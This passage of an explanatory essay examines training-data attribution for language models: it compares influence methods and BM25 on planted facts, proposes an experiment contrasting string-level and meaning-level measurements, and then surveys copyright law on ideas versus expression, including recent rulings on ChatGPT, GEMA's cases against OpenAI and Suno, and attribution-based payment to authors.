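| Word order of questions | up to 51% |
| "Anymore" and similar words | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | 35% |
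| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

BM25 scored 100% on "The boy hurt himself", presumably because the right and wrong versions differ only in a word like "himself", which the search can look for. It matched the best influence method on the word order of questions and did worse on everything else, including facts. K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, was best on grammar, and TrackStar was best on facts. The simplest method, which uses no Hessian, was the weakest overall.

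Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself", because it also links a word late in the sentence to the boy. Even for grammar, the retrieved sentences that had the target pattern usually contained the same key word as the query. For reflexives such as "himself" and for the word order of questions, fewer than 3% of these sentences used a different form. For "anymore" and similar words, about 30% did, so a sentence with "ever" could support one with "anymore".

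The test for whether the model learned something from the removed sentences is loose. If the two models' answers on the word order of questions were independent, the full model would be right and the filtered model wrong on about 33% of the pairs (0.587 × 0.555), although accuracy fell by only 14 points. Many of the pairs that passed could therefore be lucky guesses, for which no sentence was responsible. Sindlinger and colleagues had only one full model and one filtered model for each corpus, so they could not separate the lucky guesses from the rest. They also searched only a sample of 5 million sentences, plus the sentences for each fact, rather than the whole corpus.

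### Names, short answers and fine-tuning

Planting facts lets researchers know where the sources are, but it makes parts of the problem easier. An invented name appears in the question and almost nowhere else except the true sources, so it is an almost perfect cue for a word search. Akyürek and colleagues weakened this cue by giving each entity four names, but they did not remove it. A test could go further by using one name only in the sources and another only in the questions, with a separate document that connects them. The model would need that document to answer correctly, even though the document doesn't state the fact, so the answer key would have to include it.

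CATT's answers are one token long. There is practically only one way to write an answer such as v7, so the string and content measurements are the same. CATT can therefore test how a method handles varied wording in training documents, but not whether averaging over different wordings of an answer improves a ranking. Yu and colleagues list single-token answers as a limitation of their study. FakeWiki's reference answers have at most five words, which leaves a little more room for variation, but much less than a full sentence would.

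Fine-tuning also differs from pretraining. In CATT the planted documents were the entire training set, and the models trained on each one up to 200 times. This lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, from 49.5% for the original model to 31.5% for one copy trained on the functions, 33.9% for one trained on the sorting rules, and 19.7% for one trained on the functions with decoys. In pretraining, a model trains on most documents far fewer times, among hundreds of millions of others, so the gradients and the competition between documents would both differ. Li and colleagues came a little closer by continuing the pretraining of their models, but they still used only invented text, repeated three times.

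### One experiment for four measurements

No published study appears to have compared the string measurement, the paraphrase average, the probability of a meaning class and a concept direction on the same planted facts. Sindlinger and colleagues used only the standard string loss and suggest trying the concept-based alternative in future work.

The experiment needs full-sentence answers that the model can word in more than one way. The researcher could invent 200 facts and give each two stock phrasings. For Quenby these might be "the river silted up" and "mud choked the channel". She would write 25 documents for each fact, all of similar length so that short ones have no advantage:

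| Document | "silted up" | "mud choked" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| States why Quenby's ferry stopped | 5 | 5 | |
| Gives the same reason for another village | 5 | 5 | |
| Describes Quenby's ferry without the reason | | | 5 |

The researcher would mix these 5,000 documents into a much larger body of ordinary text and train the model on each of them the same number of times. The researcher would stop training before the model gave the reason in nearly every answer, so that the content gradient does not vanish.

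She would then ask each question in new words, sample several hundred answers, and have a judge mark those that give the right reason. Because she knows the facts, she can check the judge's verdicts by hand. From the marked answers she would pick one in each phrasing, as if two users had received them. For each of these answers she would compute:

1. the log-probability of that exact string;
2. the average log-probability of 20 rewordings by another model;
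3. the log-probability of the claim, estimated from all the marked answers;
4. the activation of a concept direction built from the marked and unmarked answers.

One pass over the corpus is enough for all four, because only the answer's vector changes. She could repeat the comparison with log-odds gradients for the documents, but that would require a second pass.

Comparing the two received answers would measure the effect of wording. If the string measurement follows phrasing, the "silted up" documents should rank higher for the first answer and the "mud choked" documents for the second, including those about other villages. The ranking by the claim's probability should be almost the same for both answers, because it uses the same marked answers. The paraphrase average would probably fall between these two measurements, depending on which phrasing the other model produces more often.

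A ranking can look right and still fail to predict what happens in training, so the researcher would also retrain the model. For half of the facts, she would remove the ten highest-ranked documents under each measurement, and she would keep the documents for the other facts to check for general damage. She would do the same with BM25's top ten and with ten random planted documents, using several random seeds each time. She would then measure how often the retrained models give the right reason and how probable they make the original string.

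Both numbers are necessary because removing a document about another village's silted-up river could lower the probability of the string but barely change how often the model gives the right reason in other words.

If the four rankings differ and the claim's probability best predicts which documents the model needs to give the right reason, the extra sampling is worthwhile. If all four rankings are nearly the same and still favour shared phrasing, the problem lies mostly in the documents' gradients, and a change like log-odds would help more than a better way of measuring the answer.

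## Ideas and expression in copyright law

Copyright law also distinguishes what a text says from how it says it. An author can stop others from copying the way she expressed an idea, but not from using the idea. This distinction resembles the split between the content term and the wording term, but it doesn't match it exactly. Copyright protects a detailed plot, which belongs to the content term, but not a stock phrase, which belongs to the wording term. A method that separated the two terms may therefore not, by itself, give courts the evidence they need when an author sues over a chatbot's answer.

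### The rule that ideas are free

Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act denies protection to any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle or discovery, however an author describes it. Article 9(2) of the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, which UNCTAD's *Copyright Works* reproduces, requires members of the World Trade Organization to follow a similar rule. The article extends copyright "to expressions and not to ideas", and also excludes procedures, methods of operation and mathematical concepts. Copyright does not protect facts either. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* gives the example of names and addresses in a telephone directory.

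The American rule goes back to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), a Supreme Court case about a book that explained a bookkeeping system. The Court held that copyright in the book gave its owner no exclusive right to the system. It compared the book to a treatise on medicines, whose author cannot use copyright to stop others from making the medicines. In a passage quoted in CALI's *Limitations on Copyrightability*, a chapter of a legal casebook, the Court says that copyright covers the explanation, while only a patent can secure an exclusive right to use what is explained. By the same reasoning, the food-science article's author has rights in her sentences but not in the chemistry of bread, so a chatbot can explain that chemistry in other words without her permission.

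The line is harder to draw in fiction, where the author invents what she describes. The leading American discussion is by the judge Learned Hand (1930), in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures Corporation et al*. Nichols claimed that Universal had taken its film *The Cohens and the Kellys* from her play *Abie's Irish Rose*. In both works, a Jewish family and an Irish family quarrel over their children's marriage and make peace after a grandchild is born. Hand observed that any play can be described more and more generally by leaving out more of what happens, until all that remains might be a sentence about the theme, or only the title. At some point the descriptions become too general to protect, because otherwise the playwright could stop others from using her ideas. Hand wrote of this point, in a line quoted in Marquette University Law School's *Learned Hand* (2018), "Nobody has ever been able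 to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." He found the film too unlike the play to infringe.

### Copying in fact and substantial similarity

A copyright owner who sues for infringement must prove that the defendant actually copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the parts of the work that copyright protects (*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, Southern District of New York, 2025). Courts usually test similarity by asking whether an ordinary observer would overlook the differences and conclude that one work came from the other. If a work mixes protected and unprotected elements, a court applies a "more discerning" version of the test, which compares only the protected elements.

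Infringement requires actual copying, often called copying in fact, which concerns how the later work came to exist. Direct evidence is rare, so a plaintiff usually shows that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share features that copying would explain. The copying need not be deliberate. In *Fred Fisher v. Dillingham* (1924), Judge Learned Hand ruled against the composer Jerome Kern for reusing a musical figure that Kern had probably copied without realising it.

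Someone who creates a similar work independently does not infringe. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation* (1936), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit wrote that a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" but by some magic composed the same poem would be its author.

*Sheldon* also shows that a work can infringe without repeating another's sentences. The play and the film both drew on a real murder trial, which anyone could write about. In the play, a former lover threatens to expose a woman's past, and she notices a bottle of strychnine. The court found that the film had taken the play's particular characters and sequence of events, not just the history.

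### Four combinations of wording and protection

Shared wording and legal protection can occur separately or together, which gives four cases.

| | Copyright protects what the output shares with the source | Copyright does not protect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording shared** | A chatbot prints the lyrics of a recent song | A chatbot uses a stock phrase, such as "It runs on a" |
| **Wording not shared** | A chatbot retells a novel's plot in detail, in new words | A chatbot lists the facts in a news article, in new words |

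A different measurement suits each case:

| Output | Measurement most likely to find the source | What it could help prove |
|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics | The string's probability, or a plain text search | Copying in fact; the text search also finds the passage to compare for similarity |
| Stock phrase | The string's probability | Copying in fact at most, which doesn't matter because the phrase is free |
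| Retold plot | The probability of a class defined by characters and events | Copying in fact |
| Restated facts | The probability of a class defined by those facts | Nothing that matters for infringement, though it may identify someone who deserves credit |

The retold plot shows why the content term and the legal category of ideas do not match. The term log p(C|x) covers everything the answer says, and for a novel that includes the characters and events the author invented. As in the drug-trial example, one can add a broader class, I, that contains C. Here it consists of all answers that express the same general idea, and the string's log-probability then has three parts:

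log p(y|x) = log p(I|x) + log p(C|x,I) + log p(y|x,C)

For a novel, copyright covers roughly the last two terms, the detailed plot and the wording. For a news article, it covers only the wording, because the details in the middle term are facts. The formula is the same in both cases, but whether copyright covers the details depends on whether the author invented or reported them, which no measurement on the model can determine.

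Even the last term includes elements that copyright does not protect, such as ordinary grammar, stock phrases and an author's general style. A document could score highly on this term because it led a model to write in short, dry sentences, although copying a style is not infringement.

The breadth of I also has to come from somewhere, and Hand's series of abstractions shows how much depends on it. Here is one such series for George R. R. Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones*:

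| What an output shares with the novel | Protected? |
|---|---|
| Its sentences | Yes |
| The exiled Viserys marries Daenerys to the warlord Khal Drogo, and the other characters and events in similar detail | Possibly, if a jury finds enough of them |
| An exiled prince marries off his sister to win an army | Probably not on its own |
| Noble families fight over a throne | No |

Each row could define a meaning class, and the classes have different sources. Many fantasy novels and history books could raise the probability that a model writes about noble families fighting over a throne, but far fewer documents could lead it to mention Khal Drogo. To address the legal question, an investigator would therefore need the class in the second row and would have to justify that choice to a court.

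### What an influence score could prove

An influence score is evidence about copying in fact, because it estimates whether a document made the output more probable. It is not evidence of substantial similarity, which a judge or jury decides by comparing the two works. A novel might strongly influence a chatbot's stories about royal families even if no story resembles it closely enough to infringe.

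Plaintiffs will often not need an attribution score even to prove copying in fact. If a book was in the training data, the developer had access to it, and a close resemblance between the book and the output supplies the remaining proof. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports that, at an early stage of the case, a New York court found it enough for this element that the plaintiffs alleged access and outputs based on their books.

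A low score for the novel would not disprove copying either, because the model may have learned the plot from reviews and fan pages. That is no defense, since someone who copies from a copy still copies the original. A court would want to know how the output would change if the novel and everything derived from it were removed from the training data, which is much harder to test than removing the novel alone.

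Influence scores could matter more when a defendant points to an older source that anyone may use. The question in *Sheldon* was whether the film's story came from the historical trial or from the play. A developer might argue that a chatbot learned a story from court records rather than from a recent novel based on them. If a model retrained without the novel and its derivatives still produced the same story, including the details the novelist claims to have invented, that would be strong evidence of independent creation. An influence score on the existing model would be much weaker evidence, because these scores predict the results of retraining poorly.

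Training-data attribution also misses text that a model retrieves by search while answering. According to the complaints summarised in the Southern District of New York's opinion, some of the products at issue combine OpenAI's models with Microsoft's Bing search engine and paraphrase the search results.

### Rulings on summaries of news and novels

Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York has ruled on ChatGPT's summaries of both news articles and novels, with opposite results.

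In the news ruling, on 4 April 2025, Stein dismissed part of a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes the magazine *Mother Jones*. That part concerned what the Center called abridgments, which were detailed summaries of its articles, usually in bullet points. The summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, and arranged the facts differently. Stein relied on the principle that others may copy the facts in an article but not its precise wording. He ruled as a matter of law, meaning that he thought no reasonable jury could find the summaries substantially similar to the articles.

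Some news summaries may still infringe copyright. The publishers could still pursue their claims about outputs that allegedly reproduced articles word for word or almost word for word. In a separate case against the AI company Cohere, described by the law firm Miller Johnson (2025), a court found it plausible that summaries by Cohere's model Command were substantially similar to the publishers' articles. Some of Command's outputs allegedly copied whole paragraphs, and the court found it plausible that the examples copied more than facts.

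The ruling on novels came on 27 October 2025, in a case brought by Martin and other authors. Stein refused OpenAI's request to dismiss their claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their books, and used as an example a summary of *A Game of Thrones* that a user had obtained from ChatGPT. *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025), published by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, quotes the passage in which he wrote that a reasonable jury could find the summary substantially similar to the novel because it incorporated the novel's setting, plot and characters. His reasoning did not depend on shared sentences. Loeb & Loeb mention a second example, an outline for an alternative sequel.

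OpenAI argued that these summaries were like the news summaries Stein had allowed six months earlier. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) notes that Stein distinguished them in a footnote. The difference follows from the rule on facts, because a journalist who reports that a company polluted a river did not invent the pollution, whereas Martin invented Viserys marrying his sister to Khal Drogo.

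Neither decision settles whether ChatGPT infringed the novels. On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides only whether the plaintiffs' case could succeed if their factual claims are true. Law360 reported that Stein also wrote that he was expressing no view on fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission.

### Lyrics, melodies and the Munich court

Two German cases concern outputs much closer to the originals. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics, and the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favour on 11 November 2025. According to a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the court found that OpenAI made unauthorised copies both when GPT-4 and GPT-4o memorised the lyrics and when chatbots reproduced them in their answers. The court held that a model's parameters could be a copy even though the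 model stores only probabilities. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than the users who typed the prompts. Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright* reports that OpenAI has appealed.

The court decided a similar case against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026, this time over the music of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", but not the lyrics. According to DATEV's German account, *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*, GEMA obtained its evidence by giving the generator each song's original lyrics, title and musical style, with no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Suno argued that its model had learned only general patterns, and that the prompts and statistical regularities explained any resemblance.

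GEMA's method works like an attribution experiment. The prompt contained no melody, so a matching melody had to come from what the model had learned or from chance. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* explains that the court ruled out coincidence because the songs were too long and complex. This inference is sound for a whole melody and needed no gradients, but it would be much weaker for a short claim, such as the one about bread, that many people could write independently.

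The Suno decision is also open to appeal, and courts in other countries may not agree that a model can be a copy. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* contrasts the Suno decision with the High Court of England's November 2025 decision in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, which concerned an image generator.

### Training as a separate act of copying

A developer also copies works when it collects them for training, before the model has produced anything. Whether this is lawful in the United States depends mostly on fair use. A judge weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. For this claim, a plaintiff only has to show that the work was in the training data, because the copying happened whether or not the work measurably affected any output.

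ROSS trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, decided on 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use, although ROSS never showed users the headnotes. The law itself is free to use, and anyone can summarise a judicial opinion, but the court found the editors' summaries original enough for copyright. ROSS argued that it had copied only as an intermediate step. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains that such copying can be justified if it is the only way to reach unprotected material. The court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying," since ROSS could have used the opinions themselves and chose the headnotes because they were easier.

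The court set generative AI apart from ROSS's tool, which could not write new text. Two California judges had ruled for developers of generative models in June 2025, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training a language model on books was fair use, but he did not extend that finding to the copies Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites and kept. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence that its models would flood the market for their books. He added that training on copyrighted works without permission will often be illegal.

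Market dilution is the theory that AI text could harm a market by flooding it. The harm can come from outputs that resemble no particular book, so a plaintiff could rely on the theory without tracing any output to her work. The law professor Matthew Sag objects in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that individual rights are a poor fit for this kind of collective, speculative harm.

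Official guidance has not resolved the matter. In its report of 9 May 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that some training is fair use and some is not. It also said that a model's parameters may themselves involve copying if the model has memorised substantial protected expression, which is close to the Munich court's view. In a brief filed in the OpenAI litigation in September 2026, the US government argued that training on copyrighted material does not in itself break copyright law. OpenAI asked the court on 4 September to rule in its favour on the authors' claims without a trial. The publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, are awaiting a similar decision. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the court had not ruled by 2 November.

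### Measuring non-literal copying

Most technical tests of copying look for repeated strings, so they would miss ChatGPT's summary of Martin's novel. *CopyBench* (2024) adds a test for non-literal copying. It prompts a model to write an original story and checks whether the story shares events or characters with popular copyrighted fiction, even if no sentence matches. It also measures how well the model recalls facts from the books and how fluently it writes. A method that blocks copying could easily damage both, and copyright does not require removing facts about a book from a model.

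The researchers found both literal and non-literal copying more often in larger models. Methods that block copying during generation mostly reduced literal copying, which would be expected if they only prevent the model from repeating strings.

*CopyBench* measures resemblance, so it is closer to the legal test of similarity than an influence score is. But copyright does not necessarily protect a shared event. Two detective stories may both end with the detective gathering the suspects in a room, and nobody owns that scene. A count of shared events gives it the same weight as a twist that only one author has used. Researchers could get closer to the legal test by comparing each generated story with many novels and giving less weight to events that are common in the genre, as BM25 does with common words. They would still need to read the closest matches, because a court considers how the events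 fit together.

The test also can't show copying in fact. A story might resemble a novel because the model trained on the novel, because it trained on reviews of it, or because the opening in the prompt suggests the same plot. A researcher could separate these explanations by running the test on a model trained without the novel, or on novels published after training ended. The similarity that remains would give a baseline for coincidence.

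### Paying authors by attribution

Some researchers propose using attribution to decide what AI developers owe authors. In 2024 Jiachen Wang, Weijie Su and colleagues suggested sharing the revenue from a generated work among copyright owners according to their Shapley values. They measure the contribution of a group of owners by how probable the generated work would be under a model trained on that group's works.

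Such a scheme needs a measurement function, and the choice of function determines who gets paid. If the function uses the probability of the exact text, the ferry document in the lighthouse example earns twice as much as the maintenance report, because the model learned to write "It runs on a" from it. If the function uses the probability of the claim, the maintenance report earns the money for a fact about a lighthouse. Copyright law would entitle neither author to payment, since one contributed a stock phrase and the other a fact.

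The main objection to paying for content is that it would charge for ideas the law deliberately leaves free. A teacher who reads the food-science article and explains stale bread to her students owes its author nothing, and the same rule allows the author to build on earlier chemists' work. If developers had to pay for every idea their models learned, someone would own ideas that *Baker v. Selden* left open to everyone. Courts have shown little interest in creating such a right. In April 2025 Stein also dismissed the newspapers' claims of "hot news" misappropriation, a doctrine that sometimes protects the commercial value of fresh news even though copyright does not protect the facts.

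One reply is that people often owe credit where the law gives no right to it. A scientist who uses a colleague's published method should cite the colleague, even though the colleague could not sue over the idea. The experts in Gupta and Pruthi's study applied this standard to AI-written research proposals. A developer could also agree to pay for useful facts, as newspapers pay news agencies, without giving anyone a right to stop others from repeating them.

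Many authors use open licences that let others reuse their work for free if they name its source. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026) warns that a blanket right to use copyrighted works would free AI developers from such terms. But these licences depend on copyright, so they cannot require credit for a fact that someone learns from Wikipedia and repeats in other words. Credit for ideas would have to come from custom or developers' own policies.

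Scale is another obstacle, and Sag argues that licensing content across the whole internet is impossible. Attribution could spare developers from negotiating a price for every page, but they would still have to find out who owns each one. Collecting societies such as GEMA, which represents more than 100,000 members in Germany, solve this problem for music because songwriters register with them, but no equivalent exists for most web pages.

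Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, the largest payment so far, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 per work before fees and costs, regardless of how much the book influenced the model. It covers only past conduct, not what the model writes, so no output had to be traced to a book. A flat sum is crude, but the choice of influence measure doesn't affect who is paid, and an author can check the amount without access to the model.

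Credit is easier to give than money because a developer can name ten sources without dividing anything between them. For the bread answer, the developer could link to the food-science article with the label "this article makes the same point", which requires only a search for a supporting document.
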